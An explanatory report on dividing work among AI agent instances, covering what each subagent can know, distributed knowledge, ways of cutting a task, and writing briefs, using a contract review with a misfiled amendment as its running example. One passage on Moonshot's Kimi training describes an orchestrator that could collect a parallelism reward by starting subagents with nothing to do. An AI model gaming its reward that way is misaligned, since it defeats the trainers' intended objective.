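# Splitting a task among AI agents: what each agent can and cannot know

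## What one model instance can observe

A large language model is a program that takes in text and continues it. Training sets the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it continues the text. A company can load the same weights many times and run the copies side by side. Each running copy, with its own text to work on, is an instance. Software can divide a large job among several instances, give each one part of the material, and have one instance combine the results. *Building multi-agent systems*, a guide for developers from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes a hierarchical version of this design.

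In that version one instance, the orchestrator, divides the task and delegates the parts to other instances, called subagents. A subagent starts with a brief, which is everything it receives at the outset, and ends with a report, which is whatever it returns to the instance that delegated to it. In between it may call tools, which are functions outside the model, such as a web search or a command that opens a file. The instance writes a request, the software runs the function, and the result comes back as more text. An instance's trace is the complete record of its inputs, reasoning text, actions and outputs.

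Suppose a buyer is about to take over a manufacturer and wants to know what the manufacturer could owe under its 60 supplier contracts. Clause 9 of contract 12, dated 3 March 2021, caps the damages the manufacturer would have to pay that supplier at €2 million. Two years later the parties signed a one-line amendment under which clause 9 of "the agreement of 3 March 2021" no longer applies, and somebody filed it with contract 41. The amendment doesn't mention liability or any sum of money. Contract 12 therefore no longer has a cap, but a careful reader who sees only that contract will conclude that damages are capped at €2 million.

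The example is invented, but its size is ordinary. In *From Data Room to Report*, Hübers, Uedelhoven and colleagues (2026) describe LEXI, a system that helps lawyers review a company before a purchase. They tested it on the files of two real German transactions, which had 76 and 73 documents. LEXI queries one document at a time, and matching amendments to the agreements they change was still a planned function. *LLMs in Interpreting Legal Documents* (2025) also lists merging amendments into master contracts as an extra difficulty for language models.

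### Four sources of knowledge

Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, studied networks of computers that exchange messages. They required that what an agent knows at a given moment depend only on its local history, meaning the information it started with and the events it has observed since. The same requirement applies to a model instance. This report also uses "know" in that limited sense, so an instance can know something if the information has reached it in a form that its output can depend on. For a language model, this can happen in four ways.

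The first is training, which leaves general knowledge in the weights. An instance can explain what a liability cap is, and how amendments usually refer to the contracts they change, without looking anything up. This knowledge stops at a cutoff date and doesn't normally include a manufacturer's private contracts. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives that model's cutoff as April 30, 2026. Splitting a task doesn't change this knowledge. If the orchestrator and all 60 subagents run on the same weights, they have the same understanding of contract law and the same gaps in it, so adding another copy adds no general knowledge. Halpern and Moses describe a close parallel, in which somebody puts information into the processors before they join the network.

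Instances with the same weights can still give different answers. *Memory vs. Context?*, a 2026 study of factual recall, cites a taxonomy in which one kind of conflict lies within the weights, and describes its symptom as different answers to differently phrased questions. Two subagents may therefore disagree if their briefs word the same question differently. They may disagree even if the wording is identical, because according to Anthropic's *Glossary*, identical inputs can produce different outputs even at the setting that makes word choice least random.

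The second source is the present context. An instance can read only a limited amount of text at one time, called its context window. Developers measure the window in tokens, which are pieces of words, each about 3.5 English characters for Claude. According to Anthropic's *Context windows*, the window includes the standing instructions, every message, documents, images, tool results, tool descriptions and the model's own output, including its reasoning text. Anthropic's newer models have windows of 1 million tokens and its older ones 200,000. GPT-6 Astra has 1,050,000, of which up to 922,000 can be input, and many Gemini models have 1 million or more, according to Google's *Long context*.

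With a current model, the buyer's lawyers can choose whether to split the review, because all 60 contracts should fit in one of the larger context windows. For *CUAD* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021), legal experts labeled 510 commercial contracts totaling 9,283 pages, or about 18 pages each. At that length, 60 contracts would run to about 1,100 pages. Anthropic equates 200,000 tokens with about 500 pages, so the contracts would take up roughly 440,000 tokens. That is more than twice what the smaller windows hold but less than half of what the larger ones hold.

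If they do split it, the context changes most. Each subagent starts with an empty window and receives the brief and one contract, so the other 59 contracts are absent from its context. An instance that works alone can also lose access to material. When a conversation nears the limit, a procedure called compaction can replace its earlier parts with a summary, and with some older Claude models the software drops the reasoning text of previous turns. A trace can therefore contain material that the instance that produced it can no longer read. Anthropic lists only two Claude models that receive a running count of the room they have left, so most instances cannot observe it.

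Tools are the third source. OpenAI lists web search, file search and a command shell among the tools that GPT-6 Astra can use. Whoever sets up the contract review decides whether the subagent reading contract 12 may open the whole collection or only its own folder, and has to make the same decision for each of the sixty contracts. A subagent that may search all the files still won't see any amendments stored elsewhere unless it thinks to search for them, and the contract it is reading gives it no particular reason to. In retrieval-augmented generation, software looks up passages that seem relevant and places them in the context. Anthropic notes that the model itself does not necessarily do the retrieving. When it doesn't, the instance sees only what the search returned and can't tell what the search missed.

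Finally, an instance can observe messages from other instances. A model that works alone receives none, but an orchestrator may learn nearly everything it knows about the contracts from them. The messages are usually short. In an example from Anthropic, a subagent looks up a customer's order history, which would add more than 2,000 tokens to the main context, and passes on only the 50 to 100 tokens that the main agent needs. The recipient sees the message but not the text it is based on. Halpern and Moses count only true things as known, and a report can be wrong, so by their standard an orchestrator that relies on reports has beliefs, some of which are knowledge.

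### Present, within reach, or used correctly

Having information in context, being able to fetch it, and being able to use it correctly are three different things, but people who argue about splitting tasks often confuse them. For example, an instance that has read all 60 contracts may not know what they jointly imply.

In *LEAPS*, Yen, Mani and colleagues (2026) show why the assumption is risky. They separate recall, where the answer is a fact in the text, from state tracking, where the model must work out the answer by applying a series of changes to a starting point. In one task, the model gets some computer files and a long series of edits, and must reproduce a few lines in their final form. With inputs of 512,000 tokens, the leading commercial models they tested scored almost perfectly on recall. The same models varied widely on state tracking, and in three artificial tasks (balls under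 swapped cups, coins moving between piles, orders in a market) they often did no better than a naive guess.

A contract with one amendment involves a very short series of changes, so finding its liability cap falls somewhere between the two abilities. With fifteen amendments, the task would be much closer to the harder one. The result may also understate what a working system can do, since Yen and colleagues told the models not to solve these tasks by writing code and did not test GPT-6 Astra.

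Other measurements show an effect in the same direction. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) compared 26 models on questions about documents at 32,000 and at 128,000 tokens. All of them did worse with the longer input, by a median of 10.4 percentage points, and most also invented more answers about things the documents did not contain. Several of those models are now old, but *General Decision Models* (2026) tested the more recent DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.3 and found accuracy lowest when the decisive sentence was near the middle of the input. Those inputs were only 4,000 to 16,000 tokens long, and it is unclear how far the pattern extends to a pile of 440,000.

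Models can also ignore supplied text that contradicts what they learned in training, according to studies reviewed in Augenstein (2026), *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*. Surprisingly, models were harder to correct on facts that change often than on facts that never change. Augenstein adds that artificial test sets exaggerate the problem, because real retrieved documents seldom contradict what the model has learned. The problem should matter even less for private contracts, because the model is unlikely to have learned a different version of clause 9.

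So an agent that reads all 60 contracts has the amendment in its context but may fail to apply it. Models do better with short, clean text, such as a single contract, but an agent given only one contract may be missing a line it needs.

### Distributed and common knowledge

A group has what the computer scientists Halpern and Moses call distributed knowledge of a fact when anyone who knew everything its members know would know that fact. For example, suppose Ann and Ben are in a class waiting for its instructor. Ann knows that the instructor always comes by the 8:10 train, and Ben knows that the 8:10 is running late. Neither knows that the instructor will be late, but the pair has distributed knowledge of it, because anyone who knew both facts would know it.

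Now suppose that every student gets a private message that the instructor will be late. Everyone knows it, but each may think that nobody else does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001), from which this half of the example comes, calls this mutual knowledge. If a student then says it aloud, it becomes common knowledge, which means that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end.

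Halpern and Moses arrange these states in a ladder. For a fact φ and a fixed group, write Dφ for distributed knowledge, Sφ for "someone knows φ", Eφ for "everyone knows φ", and E²φ for "everyone knows that everyone knows φ". Common knowledge, Cφ, is the whole endless series:

Cφ = Eφ ∧ E²φ ∧ E³φ ∧ …

Each rung implies the ones below it:

Cφ ⇒ … ⇒ E²φ ⇒ Eφ ⇒ Sφ ⇒ Dφ ⇒ φ

The levels of group knowledge are equivalent when all the processors base their knowledge on one common memory, but they differ when each processor has its own memory, as subagents with separate contexts do.

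The contract review only has to get from D to S, which happens when one instance, the orchestrator, learns that contract 12 has no cap. Halpern and Moses call this fact discovery. Common knowledge matters when several agents must act together, each relying on the others to do their part. It is much harder to get, and Halpern and Moses prove that no exchange of messages can produce it if delivery is not guaranteed. If an orchestrator copies the same instruction into 60 separate briefs, each subagent has the instruction but can't tell from it whether the others have it too.

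### What each reader of the contracts can know

| Instance | What its context holds | What it can conclude about contract 12 |
|---|---|---|
| One reader of all 60 | Clause 9 and the amendment | No cap applies, provided it connects the two |
| Reader of contract 12 | Clause 9 | Damages stop at €2 million |
| Reader of contract 41 | The amendment | Clause 9 of some other agreement is gone, subject unknown |
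| Orchestrator | 60 reports | No cap applies, if the reports carry both halves |

The two subagents are in the same position as Ann and Ben. Together they have distributed knowledge that the cap is gone, but neither can conclude this from its own text alone.

The subagent that reads contract 12 cannot notice that anything is wrong. LEXI, for instance, labels an answer as exact when the model copied it from the document, and attaches the passage and page number so that a lawyer can check it. "€2 million, clause 9" would get that label, and the passage would be genuine. A model with both documents in its context could see the contradiction, which is the kind that *Memory vs. Context?* lists as a conflict between different pieces of context. No subagent can see it when each document goes to a different one.

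The orchestrator could still put the halves together, but only if the agent reading contract 41 mentions the amendment. If that agent's brief asked whether contract 41 limits the manufacturer's liability, it could answer fully and accurately without mentioning the amendment. The orchestrator would then have 60 accurate reports and give the buyer a wrong answer. Even if it had permission to open the files itself, nothing in the reports would suggest which one to open.

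### Where the idea comes from

The practice of splitting a task among AI agents comes from two lines of work. One began in 2018 in alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend, when the research organisation Ought asked in *Factored Cognition* whether "small and mostly context-free contributions" could add up to the solution of a hard problem. The other is commercial work from 2025 onward, in which AI companies built subagents into their products to keep each context short and search more material at once. Anthropic, which sells such systems, warns that developers often use several agents where one would do better.

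## Where a task can be cut

The contract review goes wrong as soon as each subagent is assigned one contract to read. A dependency graph helps compare that division with others. It has a dot for each subtask and an arrow from A to B wherever B needs A's result. Adding up what the manufacturer could owe requires all 60 readings, so 60 arrows lead to the dot for that subtask. Two subtasks can run at the same time if no path of arrows leads from either one to the other.

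Two parts of a task are independent only if neither needs the other's result and neither's choices constrain the other's. Suppose one subagent states a cap per claim and another states a cap per year. Neither needed the other's result, but the orchestrator can't add up their figures. *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025), an essay from the research institute Epoch AI, gives an example from programming. Instances of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, can all edit the same files, so one instance's changes may conflict with another's.

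A dependency graph contains only the arrows that the planner knows about. Nobody planning the review would draw an arrow from contract 41 to contract 12, because the only sign of a link is a line that no one has read yet. This is a cross-part dependence, meaning that the right answer to one part depends on the content of another. The planner has to divide the files before reading them, but can find this kind of dependence only by reading them.

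### Four cuts through the same contracts

A cut by material gives every subagent the same question and a different portion of the text. The Chinese company Moonshot advertises its AI product Kimi with a search for the top three creators in each of 100 YouTube niches, using one subagent per niche. That works because the best chess channel has no bearing on the best woodworking channel. In the contract review, this cut hides the amendment because contracts 12 and 41 can go to different subagents. Larger portions don't necessarily fix this. Splitting the 60 contracts into equal consecutive runs separates the two even when there are only two runs, and random groups of ten would put them together about 15% of the time.

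A cut by step gives each instance one stage of the work on all the material. One instance could list every clause that limits damages, another could list every document that changes an earlier agreement, and a third could match the two lists. This split catches the amendment, because the instance listing changes doesn't need to know that the amendment concerns liability. But a planner who thinks of only two steps, finding the caps and adding them up, misses the amendment again. The two instances making the lists must also each read all 60 contracts, so their contexts are as long as a single reader's.

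Cutting a task by role gives each instance a specialty, such as liability, tax or employment. All of them may have every file in context, including the amendment. But the liability specialist is looking for language about damages, and the amendment has none, so it could easily go unreported.

The instances can also take rival hypotheses. For contract 12, one would look for evidence that the cap holds and another for evidence that it has lapsed. The second has a reason to search every folder for later documents that mention 3 March 2021, so this cut is the most likely to find the amendment. But 60 contracts would need up to 120 instances, and somebody has to think of the possibility that a cap has lapsed.

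### Older theories of a good boundary

In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), Herbert Simon argued that many complex systems are nearly decomposable, meaning that interactions are strong within each part and weak between parts. He imagined a building with thick walls between rooms and thin partitions between the cubicles in each room. Temperatures even out quickly within a room and slowly between rooms. One can therefore study a room by itself over a short period, and over a longer period it affects the other rooms only through its average temperature. Similarly, a subagent's report works well when the rest of the system needs only a summary of the subagent's work.

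A pile of contracts may not be nearly decomposable, even though most clauses get their meaning from the contract they are in. Simon's condition requires weak links between parts, and a rare link can still be strong. For example, the only link in the pile might be a clause in contract 41 that removes a €2 million limit in contract 12. A summary of what contract 41 is mostly about would omit that clause.

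David Parnas's *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* (1972) compared two designs for a program that produces an alphabetical index. One design had a module for each processing step. Most of the modules depended on how the program stored its text, so changing the storage meant changing most of the program. In the other design, each module hid one decision that was likely to change, and the rest of the program could use the module without knowing that decision. Parnas called this information hiding, and he advised against starting from a flowchart of steps.

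By this standard, a boundary between agents is good if the other agents don't need the information it hides. The subagent that reads contract 41 can keep the delivery schedule to itself, but it has to pass on the amendment. An orchestrator that hands out files it hasn't read will find this harder to judge than Parnas's programmers did, because they knew what they were hiding.

### Measuring the loss from a cut

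Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?*, offer a way to say where a divided task lost its accuracy. Their system cuts a long text into chunks, gives each chunk to a worker (a subagent) and has a manager instance merge the reports. Let S be the score of an answer and y\* the correct answer. Let a\* be the best reports that the chosen format allows and â the reports that the workers actually write. Let h be the actual manager and h\* the best possible one. The framework then has three ratios:

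ρ_task = S(h\*(a\*)) / S(y\*)

ρ_agg = S(h(a\*)) / S(h\*(a\*))

ρ_model = S(h(â)) / S(h(a\*))

The task ratio measures what survives the cut if everybody does a perfect job afterwards. The aggregator ratio measures what the real manager loses when it merges perfect reports, and the model ratio what the workers' own mistakes cost. Multiplied together, the middle terms cancel and leave S(h(â)) / S(y\*), the share of the ideal score that the whole system keeps. With ratios of 0.95, 0.9 and 0.8, for example, it keeps about 68%. Xu and colleagues define each loss as L = −log ρ, so that the losses add up:

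L_system = L_task + L_agg + L_model

They call the three losses task noise, aggregator noise and model noise. The missing amendment could fall under any of them. If the brief covers only liability, the omission is task noise, and a better model wouldn't remove it. If the brief also covers changes to other agreements and the subagent overlooks the line, the omission is model noise. If the report includes the line but the orchestrator fails to connect it with contract 12, the loss is aggregator noise. So task noise depends on both the task and the form of the reports, and changing one question in the brief can remove it.

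Xu and colleagues also prove that chunking gives a lower loss than a single reader on long enough inputs, under two assumptions. The first is that the single reader's loss grows faster than linearly with input length. The second is that the loss per chunk, including the overhead of merging, stays below a fixed bound. The split system's loss then grows at most linearly, so the single reader's loss eventually exceeds it.

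This is less useful in practice than it seems. If the logarithmic loss grows in proportion to length, the score shrinks exponentially, so the split system might win with a nearly worthless answer. The measured scores also only partly support the growth assumption. When a list of numbers doubled from 64,000 to 128,000 tokens, the loss grew 2.6-fold for Meta's Llama 3.1 70B but only 1.8-fold for OpenAI's GPT-4o, slightly less than proportional.

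The experiments are more informative than the proof. Xu and colleagues gave several models six tasks with 128,000 tokens of input, either whole or in chunks of 1,000 to 64,000 tokens. The results below are for Llama 3.1 70B. All scores run from 0 to 1, but the measure differs between tasks, so scores can be compared only within a row.

| Task | One reading | 1,000-token chunks | Best chunk size tried |
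|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the value stored under a key | 0.15 | 0.99 | 1.00 (16,000 and 32,000) |
| Find the kth smallest or largest number | 0.09 | 0.47 | 0.57 (16,000) |
| Answer open questions about a text | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.63 (16,000) |
| Answer multiple-choice questions | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.46 (4,000) |
| Summarize a book | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.28 (8,000) |
| Name a masked character in a script | 0.18 | 0.04 | 0.17 (64,000) |

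Chunking helped on five of the six tasks, but on three of those five the smallest chunks did worse than a single reading. On the number task, Llama with 16,000-token chunks beat GPT-4o, which scored 0.33 when reading the whole list. Picking the best chunk size after seeing the results makes chunking look slightly better than it is. But Xu and colleagues found that trying each size on five documents was enough to match the best score on the open questions for all three models they tested.

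They treat the masked character task as the case where task noise dominates, because the clues to who is speaking are spread over the whole script. That may be right, but the evidence is weak. A single reading scored only 0.18, so the result mainly shows that the model could hardly do the task, with or without chunking.

Better instructions reduced the loss in merging. To find the second-smallest number in a list, a naive system would ask each worker for the second-smallest number in its chunk. With the chunks 1, 5, 9 and 2, 7, 8, the workers would return 5 and 7, and no manager could recover the right answer, 2. Xu and colleagues had a planner, another model instance, rewrite the instructions, and it asked each worker for its two smallest numbers. Letting neighboring chunks overlap by 1,000 tokens helped less. With 16,000-token chunks, Llama's score fell from 0.63 to 0.54 on open questions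 and stayed at 0.07 on the masked character. Overlap can only help with links between neighboring chunks, and the amendment is 29 contracts away from the clause it removes.

All the models in that table and its comparisons date from 2024, so the length at which chunking starts to help has probably increased since then. Task noise is less likely to have changed, because it comes from how the task is cut and the form of the reports.

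### Writing the links down

If a planner does know about a dependence, it can record it. Hernández-Gutiérrez, Alakuijala and colleagues (2025), in *Recursive Decomposition with Dependencies for Generic Divide-and-Conquer Reasoning*, describe an algorithm for this, in which one model does all the thinking and ordinary code keeps track of the order:

1. The model either declares a problem simple enough to solve directly or splits it into subproblems with labels such as P-1 and P-2. If P-2 needs the result of P-1, the text of P-2 contains "{P-1}".
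2. The code reads these labels as arrows, has the model solve P-1 first, and then puts the result into the text of P-2.
3. Any subproblem that is still too hard goes through the same split again.
4. The model merges the solutions of the subproblems into a solution of the problem above them, until it reaches the original one.

In their example, the model has to replace each name in the list Lucy, Abdou, Olivier with its length plus one, reverse the list and return the first two items. P-1 replaces the names, and P-2 is "Reverse the list: {P-1}". P-1 splits again into three questions about word length, which can run at the same time, and a fourth subproblem that adds one to each of their answers. The correct result is 8, 6. In the step-by-step run in the appendix, the model counts six letters in "Olivier" instead of seven. This mistake passes through the links between subproblems, so the final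 answer is 7, 6.

The approach has to meet a condition before it can pay off. Write φ_d for the chance of a correct split, φ_m for the chance of a correct merge, φ_u for the chance of solving the whole problem directly, and φ₁ … φ_w for the chances of solving the w parts. The accuracy of the split system is

φ_d × φ_m × φ₁ × … × φ_w

No factor can be larger than 1, so the product can exceed φ_u only if φ_d × φ_m does. This means splitting and merging together must be more reliable than solving the problem directly. The formula assumes that one bad part ruins the answer, which isn't always true. In one run, the model wrote a subproblem about a list but left out the list. The merging step detected the omission and solved the original problem itself.

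Hernández-Gutiérrez and colleagues tested Llama 3 70B on picking a letter from each word in a list and joining the letters. They compared the algorithm with ordinary step-by-step reasoning, which they ran repeatedly, taking a vote among the answers, so that both methods used similar amounts of computation. With general-purpose examples in the prompt, the algorithm became more accurate than ordinary reasoning somewhere between 10 and 20 words. Its own accuracy still fell from 93% at 5 words to 11% at 90, even though the model made no errors in splitting. These are toy problems and an old model, so the crossover point is weak evidence about current systems.

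The algorithm would not have protected the buyer, because the model writes the labels when it splits the problem. In the list example, the instructions show that the reversal comes after the replacement. In the contract review, the only evidence of a link is in the folder for contract 41. An instance would first have to search all the files for references to other agreements, and the planner could then draw the arrows from that instance's list.

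### Who makes the cut

In the simplest arrangement, a person writes down the division in advance. According to Epoch AI, the prompts for Claude Research, Anthropic's research product, in 2025 named roles, such as a subagent for searching and one for citations, and specified how many subagents to start.

Fixed code can also do part of the work of dividing a task, such as cutting a text into equal lengths, which takes no judgment. In *ArcticSwarm* (2026), a system for long research questions, the orchestrator writes the tasks but the code controls the roles. The code changes the subagent's profile, tools and instructions at each assignment, so the same subagent may browse for one task and later review another subagent's work. The code also limits the system to 16 subagents.

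A prompted planner is more flexible. It is a model instance instructed to divide whatever task arrives, as in the algorithm above and in the large programming projects of Cursor, a maker of coding software. *SwarmBench* (2026), a test of how well models do this job, lists what the orchestrator decides for each subagent: its role, model, tools and local context. These decisions can be poor. In one prompt that Xu and colleagues print, the planner had to divide a multiple-choice question about what to wear to a graduation. It told every worker to concentrate on one of the four options without saying which.

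The newest approach is to train the orchestrator, the model that divides the work, by reinforcement learning, which runs the model on many tasks and adjusts its weights to make well-rewarded behavior more likely. Epoch AI predicted in August 2025 that such training would replace hand-written roles. The orchestrator needn't be the largest model. *Small Model as Master Orchestrator* (2026) trains a model with 4 billion weights to split problems into parallel subtasks for models with 20 to 30 billion.

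The best-documented commercial case is *Kimi K2.5* (2026), Moonshot's report on its own model. Moonshot trains only the orchestrator and keeps the subagents' weights fixed. The reason is that a correct final answer doesn't prove that every subagent did well, and a wrong one doesn't prove that they all failed, so a reward for the final answer is a poor guide to which subagent to change. The orchestrator's reward for an attempt is

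r = λ₁ · r_parallel + λ₂ · r_finish + r_perf

The last term, r_perf, rewards the quality of the final result. Moonshot added r_parallel, a reward for starting subagents, because an orchestrator in training can settle into doing everything itself, which the report calls "serial collapse". But the orchestrator can collect that reward by starting many subagents with nothing useful to do. To discourage this, Moonshot added r_finish, a reward for subtasks that subagents complete. Moonshot lowers λ₁ and λ₂ to zero during training, so that by the end only r_perf counts.

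Moonshot also limits the number of "critical steps" instead of the total number of steps. For each stage of the work, it adds the orchestrator's own steps to those of the slowest subagent, and then it sums the stages. Suppose the orchestrator takes one step to start three subagents, which need 10, 12 and 40 steps. The stage counts as 41 critical steps. If the orchestrator divided the same 62 subagent steps into 20, 21 and 21, the stage would count as 22. Under this rule, starting more subagents helps only if it shortens the longest branch. The training prompts include no instruction to work in parallel, but they contain tasks too large to finish one step at a time within the limit.

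According to the report, accuracy and parallelism both rose during training, and the finished swarm outscored a single K2.5 agent on three search and research benchmarks. Outsiders can't easily check how much of the improvement came from the training. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey, notes that Moonshot did not publish enough detail to reproduce the work. The survey found no other company that explicitly disclosed training its orchestrator this way. Kimi's *K2.6 Agent Swarm [Beta]* describes the same method for the next version. Kimi's *Agent Swarm*, a help page for the later K3 Swarm, also names the method and gives a limit of 300 subagents, up from 100 for K2.5.

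An orchestrator with this training might not find the amendment. Only r_perf could train it to look for links of this kind, and only if the training tasks include them. Moonshot's tasks include analysis of long documents, but many are wide searches over independent sources. In the contract review, r_finish would be at its maximum even if the amendment were missed, because all 60 subagents would finish their subtasks.

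OpenAI has said less about its methods. In interviews reported by the newsletter Understanding AI, OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said the company now sometimes trains its models alongside other agents, giving them tools to send messages and encouraging them to pursue objectives together. Brown called this "a very difficult thing to train". Earlier reasoning models had learned to think alone, and messages from other agents disrupted their work. He credited the change mainly to more general and powerful models, and did not explain what else OpenAI had done differently.

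*s3* (Jha, Faria and colleagues, 2026) uses no orchestrator. It trains four copies of a small model to find the exit of a branching maze. Each agent explores its own copy of the same maze and decides for itself whether to message the others. All four get the same reward, which is zero if nobody finds the exit and otherwise 1 minus a penalty of up to 0.25 for the tokens the team used. A shared reward doesn't show which agents helped, which is the problem that led Moonshot to freeze its subagents. *s3* deals with it by having eight separate teams attempt each maze and reinforcing whatever the members of the better-scoring teams did.

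The agents learned to divide the maze among themselves. Communication cut repeated work by nearly half, and the teams beat the same number of agents working alone by up to 9.4 percentage points. The prompt helped them by suggesting useful kinds of messages. A maze is also unusually easy to divide, because a dead end in one branch doesn't affect what lies in the others.

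## What a subagent is told

After an orchestrator divides a task, it starts subagents with empty context windows. What they can know at first depends on what the orchestrator writes and what the software adds.

Suppose the buyer's lawyers keep the 60 contracts in 60 folders and ask Claude Code to review them. According to Anthropic's current documentation, a delegation runs like this:

1. The main instance, which acts as orchestrator, has a short description of each type of subagent in its context. It compares these with the lawyers' request and decides to delegate contract 12.
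2. It calls a tool named Agent and writes a task message that sets out the work.
3. Claude Code opens a new context window and puts the task message into it, along with some other material.
4. The subagent reads all of this and takes its first action, most likely a request to open a file in folder 12.

The other material normally consists of:

- a system prompt, meaning standing instructions, for that type of subagent, with details such as the folder it is working in
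- the project's CLAUDE.md files, where users write rules for the whole project
- a snapshot of recent changes, if the project uses the version-control program Git
- the full text of any skills that the subagent's definition lists (a skill is a set of instructions for one kind of work)
- the names of other agents it can message, if it has the messaging tool and any of them has a name

The subagent also inherits most of the main instance's tools and, by default, its permission settings. Claude Code removes the tool for asking the user a question, so the subagent can't ask the lawyers what an unclear brief means.

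A subagent doesn't receive the conversation so far, the files the main instance has read, or the skills it has loaded. It can't see the other subagents' work either. Each subagent's searches and tool results stay in its own context, and only its final message goes back to the main instance, according to Anthropic's developer guide.

Suppose the lawyers told the main instance an hour ago that the manufacturer often files amendments in the wrong folder. A subagent will know this only if the main instance repeats it in the task message or the lawyers wrote it in a CLAUDE.md file. Even the file may not help, because Claude Code's built-in search subagent, Explore, starts without it. Anthropic's reason is that most rules in the file don't need to reach Explore, since the main instance still has them when it reads the results. That doesn't work here, because an amendment that Explore misses won't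 be in the results.

Cursor has the same design. Its subagents start with a clean context, and the parent agent has to put whatever they need in the prompt.

By default, Claude Code won't start another subagent while 20 are running, so the 60 contracts would go out in batches. Batching lets the main instance use the first reports to improve the later briefs. It can also send corrections to a subagent that is already working.

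In Antigravity, Google's coding product, an ordinary subagent gets its goal from the main agent and inherits that agent's tool settings and permissions, according to *Subagents, Hooks, Scheduled Tasks, Agent Management, Voice, and Much More*, apparently a third-party copy of a Google announcement. For larger jobs, a command described in Google's *Swarm (/swarm)* starts a group of named agents that split the task and coordinate on a shared message board, while a verifier checks their work.

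### Four ways to share context

These products combine four basic designs, which differ in what an instance can see.

| Design | What a subagent sees at the start | What it can see later | When the reader of contract 12 learns of the amendment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh context with a brief | The brief and standing instructions | Whatever it opens, and messages to it | If the brief mentions it or the reader searches folder 41 |
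| Copy of the parent's context | Everything in the parent's context at that moment | Its own work, but not what the parent or other copies do next | If the parent had already read folder 41 |
| Shared message board | Its brief and the posts so far | New posts | If the reader of contract 41 posts it in time |
| Shared files | Its brief and the files it opens | Changes that other agents save | If it opens folder 41, or a common list that includes the amendment |

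In Claude Code, a fork is a subagent that starts with a copy of the parent's system prompt, tools, model and message history, and returns only its final result. A fork costs less than a fresh subagent when the task needs all that background, because the software can reuse the processing already done on the same text. But it also inherits the parent's mistakes. Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* recommends a fresh subagent for reviewing finished work, because such a subagent doesn't share the main conversation's assumptions and blind spots.

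A message board helps only if agents post what others need in time for them to use it. The reader of contract 41 won't post the amendment if it sees nothing important there, and even if it does, the reader of contract 12 may already have finished. Posting everything isn't a solution either, because agents can distract each other with too many updates. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) mentions early agents that did this.

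Shared files bring back the risk of conflicting edits. Claude Code can give a subagent its own copy of the project, and the agents in Google's swarm work in isolated workspaces "so edits never collide", as the head of Antigravity puts it in Google's *How agents are reshaping software engineering*. Separate copies stop agents from overwriting each other's work, but they also hide each agent's changes from the others until someone merges them, so two agents can make incompatible choices without noticing.

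### A poor brief and a better one

Anthropic learned how much the wording of a brief matters when it built Claude Research. At first the lead agent could give short instructions such as "research the semiconductor shortage". One subagent looked into the car industry's 2021 chip crisis, while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains.

Anthropic concluded that a brief needs an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear task boundaries. Without these, subagents repeated each other's work, left gaps or failed to find what they needed. Guidance on tools matters because an agent can't find something by searching the web if it exists only in a company's chat system.

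The lead agent also needed instructions about how much to delegate, since early versions sometimes started 50 subagents for a simple question. Anthropic wrote rules into its prompt:

- for a simple fact, one agent and 3 to 10 tool calls
- for a direct comparison, two to four subagents with 10 to 15 calls each
- for complex research, possibly more than ten subagents with clearly divided responsibilities

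Anthropic doesn't say how much better briefs improved the answers by themselves, so this is advice from experience and not a measured result.

For contract 41, a poor brief might be:

> Check contract 41 for any limits on the manufacturer's liability.

The subagent could answer "none" and be right. A better brief would be:

> We are helping a buyer find out how much the manufacturer could owe each supplier in damages. Read every document in folder 41, including letters and single pages. Look for (a) anything that limits what this supplier could claim and (b) anything that changes, replaces or ends any agreement, even if it doesn't mention liability. Start your report with the date and parties of the main contract. For each finding, quote the exact words and give the document and page. For a limit, state the amount and whether it applies per claim, per year or in total. For a change, give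 the date and clause of the agreement it refers to. If you find nothing under (a) or (b), say so. Use only the files in folder 41, and name any you can't read. Other agents are reading the other 59 folders. Don't try to work out which of their contracts a change affects, and don't add up or convert any amounts.

Part (b) gets the amendment into the report. The orchestrator doesn't know which folder contains an amendment, so it has to put part (b) in all 60 briefs. The request for the contract's date matters because the amendment identifies its target only as "the agreement of 3 March 2021". If the report on contract 12 left out the date, the orchestrator would have both halves of the answer but couldn't match them.

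This brief is easy to write after seeing the amendment. An orchestrator that hasn't seen it has to guess what might matter, and a brief that covers every possibility is very long. Google has claimed that a few dozen subagents built an operating system from a single prompt. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues point out in *Did Google’s AI agents really build an operating system for $916?* that by Google's own account the prompt ran to "many thousands of lines". Long instructions can also do harm if the orchestrator knows less about the material than the subagent will.

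### Decisions that nobody wrote down

Some developers think better briefs can't solve the problem. *Don't Build Multi-Agents* (Yan, 2025), published by Cognition, the company that makes the coding agent Devin, argues for this view. It imagines a system that has to copy the phone game Flappy Bird. The subagent building the background misunderstands its part and produces scenery in the style of Super Mario Bros. Another subagent builds a bird that moves nothing like the original, and the orchestrator has to combine the two.

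Yan recommends sharing full traces instead of individual messages. He argues that copying the user's original request into every brief isn't enough, because a real conversation has many turns and the orchestrator has probably used tools to decide how to split the work. Any detail along the way could change what the request means.

Even with the same background, subagents that work at the same time still can't see what the others are doing, so the bird and the scenery may end up in different visual styles. In Yan's words, "actions carry implicit decisions". Each subagent had to pick a style in order to draw anything, though no one had told it which to use. His default was a single agent that works through the task in sequence, so that it makes each decision with the earlier ones in context. If the task is too long for one context window, another model compresses the history.

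The same thing can happen with contracts. The better brief above requires each subagent to state whether a cap applies per claim or per year, but it doesn't define whether a fixed penalty for late payment counts as damages. One subagent might include such penalties and another might leave them out, and neither would have a reason to mention the choice.

Besides the hypothetical Flappy Bird example, Yan gives a real one. In 2024 many coding tools had a large model describe an edit in words and a small model rewrite the file to match. The small model often made the wrong edit because the description was slightly ambiguous, and a single model now usually does both jobs. This shows that a written instruction can fail even when the sender has determined exactly what should be done, though a stronger recipient might have made fewer mistakes.

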